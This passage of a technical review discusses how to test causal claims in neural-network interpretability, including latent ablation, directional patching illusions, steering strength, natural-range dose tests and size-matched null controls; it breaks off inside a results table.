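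*From Correlation to Cause* shows that a single latent may contribute little to an answer even when it seems to represent that answer. Its 1,024-latent SAE was trained on GPT-2 small's layer-9 residual stream, using indirect-object sentences with 16 names. Each name had a latent whose activation averaged 30 to 52 when that name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name. Removing one of the ten most selective latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts with its name as the answer, less than a fifth of the original difference, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

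Removing fifteen of these latents together still left 98.4% of the answers correct. This does not show that the latents can replace one another, because the top ten belong to ten different names, so most prompts lose at most one latent for their own answer. If ten of the 16 names each lose 0.67, the average drop should be 0.42, and the measured drop for ten latents was 0.39. The experiment does show that a name's most selective latent carries only part of the name's effect. Other latents may carry the rest, and later heads can still copy the name from the sentence. A direct test of redundancy would remove every latent that is active for "Mary" on prompts where the answer is "Mary".

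Selectivity was also a poor guide to a latent's causal effect. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was the repeated name, but removing it had an effect of only 0.34. The latent for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it had an effect of 1.16. Across the ten latents, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, though ten are too few to establish a trend. When the researcher reworded the prompts, the latents still responded strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

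### Removing the direction that units share

Projecting out a direction can reveal a feature that many units carry. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, removing the function-word direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random one. For the direction of a second unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Whole blocks of such units were also redundant. Removing the blocks from all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them separately added up to about 3.5.

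These results come from a 125-million-parameter model with redesigned MLP layers, in which some units compute explicit "A and B" or "A and not B" operations. Even an effect 148 times that of a random direction could be small, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually carries little of the activation. A random direction is also a weak control if the activation varies much more across inputs along the tested direction.

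Kendiukhov found a different kind of overlap in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. The experiments removed groups of latents linked to the same biological process and measured the change in latents at layer 17. Removing two latents together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times. Once two were gone, removing the third usually changed little.

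Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but the kind of redundancy that single-unit zeroing misses produces the opposite pattern. Removing a unit and its backup together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as with A and B in the toy network, whereas here joint removal did less in 94% of the measurements. Each group of three took its latents from layers 0, 5 and 11, so removing the first may already have weakened the others. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no logic gates that need several of these features at once. The data do not support this, because an AND gate also makes joint removal do less damage than the sum. In the toy network, zeroing C and D together lowers the output by 1, half the sum of their separate effects.

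### A direction that passes a patching test without carrying the signal

To patch along a direction, an experimenter replaces only the component along $v$ in prompt B's activation with its value from prompt A:

$$a_B' = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the desired output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along such a direction can produce that output even when the patched component plays almost no part in the behaviour.

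A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose an MLP layer's activation is $(h_1,h_2)$ and the model's output is $y = x + 2h_2$, where the signal $x$ bypasses the layer. On prompt A, $x=1$ and the activation is $(1,0)$. On prompt B, $x=-1$ and the activation is $(-1,0)$. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but is disconnected, because no later computation uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 on both prompts. Now suppose we patch from A into B.

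| Patched part | B's activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $(-1,0)$ | −1 |
| $h_1$ only | $(1,0)$ | −1 |
| $h_2$ only | $(-1,0)$ | −1 |
| Both coordinates | $(1,0)$ | −1 |
| Direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |

Patching along $v$ gives exactly A's output, although patching the whole layer doesn't change the output. The prompts differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the formula spreads that difference across both coordinates, including the dormant one. Projecting out $v$ is just as misleading. It changes A's activation to $(0.5,-0.5)$ and B's to $(-0.5,0.5)$, so the output is 0 on both prompts, which wrongly suggests that $v$ carried the entire signal.

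Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in layer 8's MLP activations and another in the residual stream after that layer, both meant to carry the order of the two names in an indirect-object sentence. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patched part | MLP activations | Residual stream |
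|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in that disconnected space. Every direction in the residual stream affects something downstream, so the disconnected part of the residual-stream direction was defined as the part that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries. Removing that part made little difference to the direction's effect.

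An effective direction could also be found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, and its effect was stronger than with the original weights. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the layer learned the feature.

The same mechanism helps explain why, as Peter Hase and colleagues found, changing a single MLP weight matrix can replace a fact even in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated many of these edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. The intervention almost completely failed without the direction's disconnected part. So a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

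### The reply and the current state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions can reject a genuine direction. They use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which has hidden units $(x,0,x)$ and output $2h_2+h_3$. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction $(0,0,1)$ has a disconnected part, because a change in $h_2$ can cancel a change in $h_3$. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, while patching along the remainder raises it only to 1.8, 20% of the full increase.

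That figure comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, and the output then reaches 5, so the genuine direction passes. However, the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. The test works in the two-dimensional example because the real signal travels outside the tested activation. The result therefore depends on what the experimenter counts as one component. Makelov and colleagues accept this but argue that heads and MLP layers differ enough in function to be sensible units.

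Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a low rate of changed answers can hide a meaningful effect, since three components that each shifted the logit difference this much would be enough to change the answer. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may not generalise. They reject the word "illusion" because the intervention reveals something true about the network. Their own search nevertheless produced the same location as Makelov and colleagues' work, with a direction in the residual stream changing about 70% of answers, compared with about 4% for the MLP.

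The remaining disagreement is about whether the MLP contains two real signals that always cancel, which a directional patch separates, or no relevant signal at all. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule out cancellation in any given layer, but they think it is unlikely to be common.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a test that doesn't require settling this. It proves that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the two-dimensional example, patching along $v$ raises the output by 2, patching along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 2, and patching both changes nothing. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

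Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains a direction by minimising cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, patching came close to that effect across fourteen models. They conclude that most of the excess comes from the training objective, so a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence for a direction.

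An experimenter should therefore report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. Even the effect of Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction is somewhat inflated by this standard, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. The gap is much larger for the MLP direction, at 46.7% against −8%. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) takes two other precautions. It patches in the residual stream, and it chooses subspaces because they vary independently of each other, not because patching them has a large effect.

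### States the model never reaches by itself

In the two-dimensional example, the patched activation $(0,1)$ is unlike any that the model produces on either prompt. Grant and colleagues show that such departures from natural activations are common. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. In language models, they measured departures after adding mean differences, substituting SAE reconstructions and patching along DAS subspaces.

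A departure is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later computation. If the next weight matrix $W$ maps the change $\delta$ to zero, then $W(a+\delta)=Wa$ and the layer's output stays the same. The disconnected part in the illusion is different because the patching formula uses it, before $W$ is applied, to set how far the activation moves along the dormant part.

Other departures activate hidden pathways, such as G in the toy network, or have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues construct a small classifier in which a patched activation gives the intended class, A, when a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives class C, although a context value below 1 would never produce C in a natural run. An experimenter who tested only low context values would conclude that the patch had only its intended effect.

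If the goal is only to control the model's output, an unnatural state is acceptable as long as the result is reliable in the contexts where the intervention will be used. But anyone who claims to have found the model's own mechanism needs to show that the effect does not depend on the activations being unnatural. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones and testing the intervention in several contexts.

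Grant and colleagues also add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting subspaces also transferred better to new classes. But even a small departure from natural activations can activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

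### Choosing a unit, direction, subspace or set of latents

Testing a single neuron or latent is appropriate when the claim is about that unit, for example that suppressing it is enough to change a behaviour. If removing it has no effect, the feature may still matter through other units. The choice of unit should not depend on whether it has a convincing label, because unlabelled units can also have large effects. In Kendiukhov's layer-5 analysis, eight of the 20 latents with the most downstream effects had no known biological meaning.

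A direction suits a feature with two values or a single scale, such as which name comes first, especially when many units carry it. It is safer to derive the direction from differences between inputs, and use patching only to test it, than to search for the direction with the largest patching effect. A probe can still find information that the model does not use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing the subspace that a probe used to decode distance did less damage than removing a random subspace of the same size.

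If one direction transfers only part of an effect, a subspace may transfer more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copied parts of the activations of a model before reinforcement learning into the same model after it. Copying one direction produced 22% of the accuracy difference between the two models, and copying a subspace produced 75%. A larger subspace can include more unrelated information, so this test needs controls of the same size. The eight directions with the most variance produced 22% of the difference, and a random subspace produced −3%.

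A set of latents is most useful when the experimenter wants to know what a direction or subspace contains. The set should include every latent that responds to the feature on the tested inputs, even narrow ones that may have absorbed part of a general latent. To check the set, the experimenter can project out the feature's direction on the same prompts. If that does much more damage than removing the set, either the set is incomplete or the projection has also removed overlapping features.

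## What steering shows about the model's own computation

Removing a latent or a direction can have little effect even when the model uses the feature, because other units may also carry it. Steering adds to the feature, so there is no loss for those units to make up for. But the experimenter chooses how much to add, and a large addition can change behaviour through computations that the model does not ordinarily use. To learn about the ones it does use, the experimenter also has to test the feature at values it takes without steering.

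### Making a steering vector

The most common steering vector is the difference $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ between a layer's mean activations on texts with and without a concept.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had a language model write 500 responses that express a concept such as joy. The negative set was either 500 responses expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model under study generated from an empty prompt. The steering vector $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the joyful texts are also more conversational than the negative set, adding $v$ makes the output more conversational too.

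The direction $d_j$ of an SAE latent $j$ can also serve as a steering vector, with no need for a second set of texts. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steer with

$$a' = a + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the highest activation that the latent reached in their dataset.

Experimenters usually add the steering vector to the residual stream at a middle layer, either at every token position or only at the last one. Using a middle layer leaves enough later layers to process the change. Danilov and colleagues found that steering at layer 29 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B had little effect on the text.

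### How strength changes the output

The same value of $\alpha$ can change activations by very different amounts in different papers. With a difference of means, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average activation on the negative texts to the average on the positive texts. In Danilov and colleagues' formula, $\alpha = 2$ adds twice the latent's largest contribution in the dataset. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, adds $\lambda\,\hat w\,\bar r/\sqrt d$, where $\hat w$ is the direction, $\bar r$ the average length of the activation and $d$ its number of dimensions. If $\hat w$ has length 1 and the model has 4,096 dimensions, $\lambda = 64$ adds a vector of length $\bar r$.

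Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what strength does in a simplified model, where the logits depend linearly on the steered vector and training has fitted the data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the positive texts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering then changes the token's probability from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha,$$

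where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. This average rises with $\alpha$, so a token gains probability only until the average overtakes its own $M$. Suppose "happy" starts at 10% with $M=1$, "ecstatic" at 1% with $M=2$, and all other words share 89% with $M=0$. At $\alpha=2$, "happy" has risen to 34% and "ecstatic" to 25%. At $\alpha=6$, "happy" has fallen to 2% and "ecstatic" has 98%.

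Near $\alpha = 0$, steering raises the model's loss on its training text by about $\tfrac12\alpha^2$ times the variance of $M$, so small pushes raise the loss only slightly and larger ones raise it much faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall in the probabilities of single tokens, and the U-shaped loss, in eleven language models.

As $\alpha$ grows in a real transformer, the steering vector dominates the residual stream. After the final normalisation, the logits approach those of the normalised vector alone, whatever the prompt was. An output at that strength contains information about the vector but none about how the model handles the prompt.

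As steering strength increases, the frequency of a concept in the sampled text usually rises along an S-shaped curve, but it can fall again at high strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many character traits at strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of a trait typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. For a minority of traits, mostly matters of formatting or style, expression kept rising with strength.

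Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength by finding the largest $\alpha$ at which the output has not yet degenerated, then looking below it for the value that expresses the concept best with an acceptable loss of quality. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* similarly allows only strengths at which the model's ability to tell the relevant cases apart stays within 25% of its unsteered value, and for one of its models no strength qualified. Both rules suit someone who wants to control a model, but neither compares the steered feature with its natural range, and text can be fluent at a strength far beyond any value the feature reaches without steering.

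### Uneven effects across prompts

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering does nothing or has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues had found that some behaviours could hardly be steered at all. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed up with 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors tended to be more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of training activations agreed closely in direction, and when the vector's direction separated the positive activations well from the negative ones. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

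Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. A vector's success at steering is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that exact direction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified the prompts on which steering did not produce the target word. In the most common type of failure, which made up 30% to 90% of cases depending on the task, the prompt's activation pointed against the steering direction before steering. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts. A simpler possibility is that the amount added was too small to overcome the starting value. Setting the feature to a fixed value, instead of adding a fixed amount, would separate the two explanations.

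### The case for adding instead of removing

Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation to study how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant persona, the roles it plays and the characters in its stories. They note that ablating one latent may change nothing, because feature splitting may leave other latents carrying the feature. The model may also read the same information at several token positions, and so recover at one what was removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it.

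The toy network supports their argument. Zeroing A doesn't change the output because B has the same effect, while adding to A when both are off raises it. But steering avoids the redundancy problem only on inputs where the behaviour is absent or weak. Adding to A on the clean prompt does nothing, since the pair's term is already at its maximum.

The preliminary check is less persuasive, because the model may not use those latents for the behaviour. Calling the result a false negative requires separate evidence that the model does use them. Steering cannot provide this evidence if the steered latents could have acted through a route the model does not normally use.

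Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering pushes activations outside their ordinary distribution. They used $\alpha = 2$ and $\alpha = -2$ to make the effects easy to judge, and did not study how the effects on the text vary with strength. The negative setting is especially unnatural because an SAE latent's activation cannot be negative. At $\alpha = -2$, even a latent at its peak ends up contributing in the opposite direction from normal. Strong pushes also change text easily, and between 40% and 72% of random directions, depending on the layer, passed the same test for a consistent effect.

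In a separate measurement, they used smaller pushes of a quarter or half of the average peak activation. These moved the model's later layers along the difference between its assistant and role-play states, and for one group of latents the direction was consistent. The internal shift therefore does not need an extreme push, but this does not establish that natural changes in those latents produce the same change in the text.

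### States that no prompt produces

The objection to steering is that the model may respond to a large push through a route that natural inputs never open, like G in the toy network. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost never equals the activation of any prompt. For a steered prompt $s$ and any other prompt $s'$, they consider the squared distance

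$$g(\theta) = \lVert a(s';\theta) - a(s;\theta) - v(\theta)\rVert^2$$

as a function of the model's weights $\theta$. With smooth activation functions, $g$ is an analytic function, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of weights with probability 0. They construct weights for which $g$ is not zero, so an exact match has probability 0 for randomly initialised weights, and they argue that ordinary training preserves this. The result covers difference-of-means vectors with at least two texts in each set. With only one text in each, $v$ would be the difference between two single activations, and adding it to one would give exactly the other.

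The proof does not show how close steered states are to natural ones. There are only countably many prompts, but activations vary continuously, so almost any change to an activation, however small, produces a state that no prompt produces. Copying a natural value into a single direction usually has the same result. A causal claim depends on whether the later layers respond to the steered state as they would to a natural one.

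The accompanying experiments give more information about how far steered activations are from those that text produces. On ten prompts in each of three small models, Mishra and colleagues added a vector for an "evil" persona and searched, one token at a time, for text that would reproduce the steered activations. The same search recovered the original prompts exactly from unsteered activations. For steered activations it found no match even at the first token, and the nearest natural activation usually belonged to the original token. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but not towards those of a different one. The search covered only texts of the same length as the prompt, so the result supports the theorem but doesn't show how close a longer prompt could come to the steered activations.

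An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor warning that it works through a route the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each route was inactive on every test prompt but could affect the answer when an intervention pushed later activity above its natural maximum. Liu and Chen switched the routes off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance identified those interventions with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted route lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while successes that don't depend on one often need larger changes.

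They therefore look downstream instead, rerunning the steered model with each later MLP neuron held within the range it covers on natural inputs with the same answer, and measuring how much of the decision disappears. In models without planted routes, at most 0.2% of successful mean-difference interventions lost more than a typical natural margin, even with pushes of up to five times the difference between the classes. This is good evidence that moderate mean-difference steering on simple grammatical tasks rarely depends on neurons outside their usual range. However, the test almost always misses cases in which only the combination of neurons is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their range.

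As another possible safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the steered state back onto the region between natural examples of the target class. In their four-input network, this cancels the class change that came through the hidden pathway. It also cancels the change that came through an ordinary unit, because the point halfway between the two natural class-A examples scores 0. So an effect that disappears after projection may still have used a natural route.

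### Testing a latent at natural values

Che and Li directly tested the published steering of Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity latent. They counted how often the instruction-tuned model abstained, which includes saying that it doesn't know or rejecting the question's premise. They first repeated the published method, adding 400 times the latent's direction from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown entities, abstention rose from 33% to 79%.

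They then took 400 new questions from the same pool and set the latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Without edits, the latent's median value at that token was 4.8, its 95th percentile was 15.8 and its maximum was 31.7.

| Edit | Latent's value at the name | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High natural value, at the name only | 15.5 | 37.0% | 38.5% |
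| Value reached by published steering, at the name only | 117 | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| Published steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% |

The natural value changed abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Only the value far outside the natural range clearly changed behaviour. In the table, an extreme value at the name alone accounts for 12 of the 46 points that published steering achieves, so most of that effect probably comes from steering the later tokens as well. Scoring by matching fixed phrases, as the original study did, would have given a steered abstention rate of 92% instead of 79%.

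In published work, steering raised the latent by about 113, roughly 25 times its average difference between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Liu and Chen's reassuring result covers only pushes of up to five times a class difference.

A second experiment paired common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of a latent for known entities lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The residual stream at the name therefore contained the information that improved accuracy, but this latent did not carry it.

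### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Che and Li's fractions $\rho_{\text{install}}$ and $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ come from copying a feature's natural value $z$ between matched inputs. Installation, which is denoising applied to a single feature, copies it from $x_1$, which shows the behaviour, into $x_0$, which does not. Removal does the reverse. Installation keeps the main advantage of steering, adding a signal where there was none, but takes the size of the signal from a real input.

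Downstream rescue begins by disturbing the model earlier, in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour. While this upstream edit $U$ stays in place, the experimenter restores the feature to its natural value and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{M_U(x_1;\,z\leftarrow z(x_1)) - M_U(x_1)}{M(x_1)-M_U(x_1)}.$$

Here $M_U$ is the behaviour's score with the upstream edit in place, and the numerator and denominator are again averages over many pairs. Rescue can reveal that the model uses a component when removing that component does not, because restoring one of two redundant components brings the behaviour back after an edit has disabled both.

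Installing the unknown-entity latent transferred 0.12 of the natural contrast in abstention over 148 pairs of questions, and removing it eliminated 0.07. The interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the data are consistent with the latent carrying a third of the contrast, but not most of it.

The concept might still matter even though this latent carries little of it. Che and Li therefore tested the difference of means between known and unknown entities in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they tested 147 SAE features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. The first two results columns show abstention counts, and the last shows the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's.

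| Run | Llama direction (400 pairs) | Gemma direction (148 pairs) | Agreement features (232 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$, unedited | 120 | 45 | −3.21 |
| $x_0$, feature installed | 280 | 56 | 3.71 |
| $x_1$, unedited | 299 | 86 | 4.10 |
| $x_1$, feature removed | 287 | 61 | −2.85 |
| $x_1$, upstream edit | 249 | 64 | 2.89 |
| $x_1$, upstream edit, feature restored | 262 | 66 | 3.95 |
| **Installation** | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.946 |
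| **Removal** | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.951 |
| **Rescue** | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.877 |

For Llama, installing the direction adds 160 abstentions out of a natural difference of 179, which gives 0.89. Removing it prevents only 12.

The agreement features come close to the ideal result on all three tests, with nouns that the original researchers had not used to find the features. The set covers the residual stream after each of the model's six layers, at the position where the model predicts the verb, including the last state before the logits, where a high score is easier to achieve than at a single early layer. The test is harder for the entity directions because each covers one layer at one token.

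### Reading the asymmetries

The Llama direction can nearly produce the behaviour, yet the model barely depends on it at that point. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later components rebuild the signal removed at layer 15, as GPT-2's backup heads do when the name movers are removed. Other tokens may also carry the information that the entity is unknown. In either case, 0.07 understates what the direction contributes in ordinary runs.

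But simple redundancy doesn't explain the rescue result. In the toy network, restoring A alone would fully reverse an upstream edit that switched off both A and B, giving a rescue score of 1, whereas Llama's score is 0.26. So either much of the upstream edit's effect reaches the answer by routes that restoring this direction does not repair, or later compensation distorted the measurement. Che and Li mention compensation as a possible explanation for the weak rescues in both models.

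The Gemma direction behaves more like C in the toy network, which works only together with D. If an upstream edit disabled both C and D, restoring C alone would also have no effect. Gemma's scores of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.09 roughly fit that pattern and suggest that the model needs both this direction and something else that differs between the two questions.

Both asymmetries could also come from counting abstentions. Suppose a model abstains when an internal score is above 0, and a feature supplies 2 of the 4 points separating known from unknown entities. If known entities score −1 and unknown ones 3, installing the feature raises −1 to 1 and makes the model abstain, while removing it lowers 3 to 1 and the model still abstains. The fractions are 1 for installing and 0 for removing. If the scores are −3 and 1 instead, the fractions are 0 and 1. In both cases the feature adds the same 2 points,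 whatever the rest of the score is. A continuous measure, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with an expression of uncertainty, would help distinguish this explanation from redundancy.

The Gemma latent and the Gemma direction have the same label, and Che and Li tested them at the same layer and token on the same pairs. The direction's removal score is 0.61 and the latent's is 0.07. So a weak result for one latent is not evidence that the model ignores the concept, though the direction may also include other differences between familiar and obscure entities.

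### The rule for writing a value in

"Setting a latent to 15" is not yet a complete instruction, because an SAE reads a latent with one vector and writes it with another. If $w_j$ is the encoder's vector for reading latent $j$, adding $d_j$ to the residual stream raises the latent's score by $w_j\cdot d_j$. For the unknown-entity latent this is about 0.28, not 1. To make the encoder read a target value $z^*$, Che and Li used

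$$a' = a + \frac{z^* - p_j(a)}{\hat g_j}\,d_j,$$

where $p_j(a)$ is the encoder's current score, before its activation function, and $\hat g_j\approx 0.285$ is the measured gain. The rule changes the residual stream about 3.5 times as much as simply adding the requested difference along $d_j$. The latent's weak effect at natural values is therefore not the result of too timid an edit.

For the agreement features they compared two rules. The decoder update adds the requested differences along the features' directions:

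$$a' = a + (z^*_S - z_S)\,W_{\text{dec},S},$$

where $S$ is the set of features. When the SAE encodes the result again, the values may not match the request, because the directions overlap. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to the residual stream after which the encoder reads almost exactly the requested values.

| Rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
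| Decoder update | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 |
| Encoder-constrained update | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 |

The rule that matched the feature values far more precisely reproduced the behaviour less well. Its average error in the logit difference was 1.48, compared with 0.60 for the decoder update. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an edit can produce the intended feature values and still leave the stream less like its natural state. A test that recorded only the preferred verb would have missed the difference between the rules, because both gave the right verb on about 99% of pairs.

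An experimenter can intervene on a difference-of-means direction without an SAE by setting the activation's projection onto it directly to the target value, as in mean ablation along a direction. When Che and Li wrote the entity directions through SAE decoders instead, the part of the change perpendicular to the direction was about three quarters as long as the whole change. When the projection was set directly, the perpendicular part was about 1% of the whole or less.

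### A dose test with the natural range marked

The following procedure extends Che and Li's test to a full curve, and needs little more than an ordinary steering experiment.

1. Fix the feature, layer, token positions, writing rule and behavioural score on a development set. Changing any of them along with the strength makes the curve uninterpretable.
2. Record the feature's value at those positions on ordinary inputs, separately for those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Note the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles and the extremes.
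3. Choose target values that cover this range, such as both class means and the 95th percentile, then several values beyond it, including the one that published steering reaches. Set the feature to each target instead of adding a fixed amount, so that every prompt receives the same dose.
4. Run every prompt unedited and at each target. Read the feature again after the edit to check that it reached the target.
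5. Record the side effects at each dose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the length of the change to the activation, the length of the response, and how surprising the unsteered model finds the steered text. A sudden rise in surprise often marks the point where the output begins to degenerate.
6. Plot the behaviour against the value reached, shade the natural range, and show the paired change from the unedited run with its uncertainty. Add a line for the behaviour's level on natural inputs that show it.
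7. Repeat the test in the opposite direction, lowering the feature on inputs that show the behaviour, and copy the whole residual stream at the same site between matched inputs. If even the whole state has no effect, the site or the token is wrong, and a flat curve says little about the feature.

A curve that is flat inside the shaded range and rises beyond it supports only the claim that steering the feature can control the behaviour. If the behaviour changes within the range, matched installation can show how much of the natural difference the feature accounts for, and removal and rescue can test whether the model uses the feature. Suppose natural inputs differ by 40 points, and steering raises the behaviour by 5 points within the range and by 50 points at four times the natural maximum. The result to report for the feature's ordinary role is then an eighth of the natural difference, and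 the 50-point rise is a separate result about control.

The shaded range covers only the feature's value, which is a single number, but the later layers receive a vector of thousands of numbers. A value inside the range can therefore still be unnatural in its context. An effect found there is worth repeating on differently worded prompts and, where the decision has two clear answers, testing with Liu and Chen's check of the downstream neurons.

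## Checking the methods with controls, known circuits and repeated runs

Steering a model hard enough, or removing enough of its parts, will change almost any output. To show that a component or feature has a particular causal role, experimenters need to compare the intervention with controls that disturb the model just as much but should not affect the behaviour in the same way.

### Equally large disturbances at the same place

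Replacing an activation $a$ with its average $\mu$ amounts to adding $\Delta = \mu - a$ to the residual stream. The output may change because the model has lost the information in $a$, or because that point in the network is sensitive to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the two explanations with a size-matched null, which adds the same numbers in a different order. If $\Delta = (-3, 0, 2)$, one shuffled version is $(2, -3, 0)$. It has the same length and enters at the same place, but its direction no longer has anything to do with what the component computed. A second null keeps the order and flips signs at random. The content effect is

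$$C = \text{accuracy}_{\text{null}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}},$$

which is positive when the real ablation does more damage than the null.

They ran the test on 50,000 images in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence in a running state. They compared it with DeiT-Small and Swin-T, which use only attention. The drops below are in percentage points of accuracy, and each null is the average of ten shuffles.

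| Removed | Drop, real ablation | Drop, shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, attention block L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, attention block L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| MambaVision-T, all six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 | +2.10 |
| MambaVision-T, all six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 | +12.77 |
| DeiT-Small, first attention layer | 1.4 | 10.1 | −8.7 |

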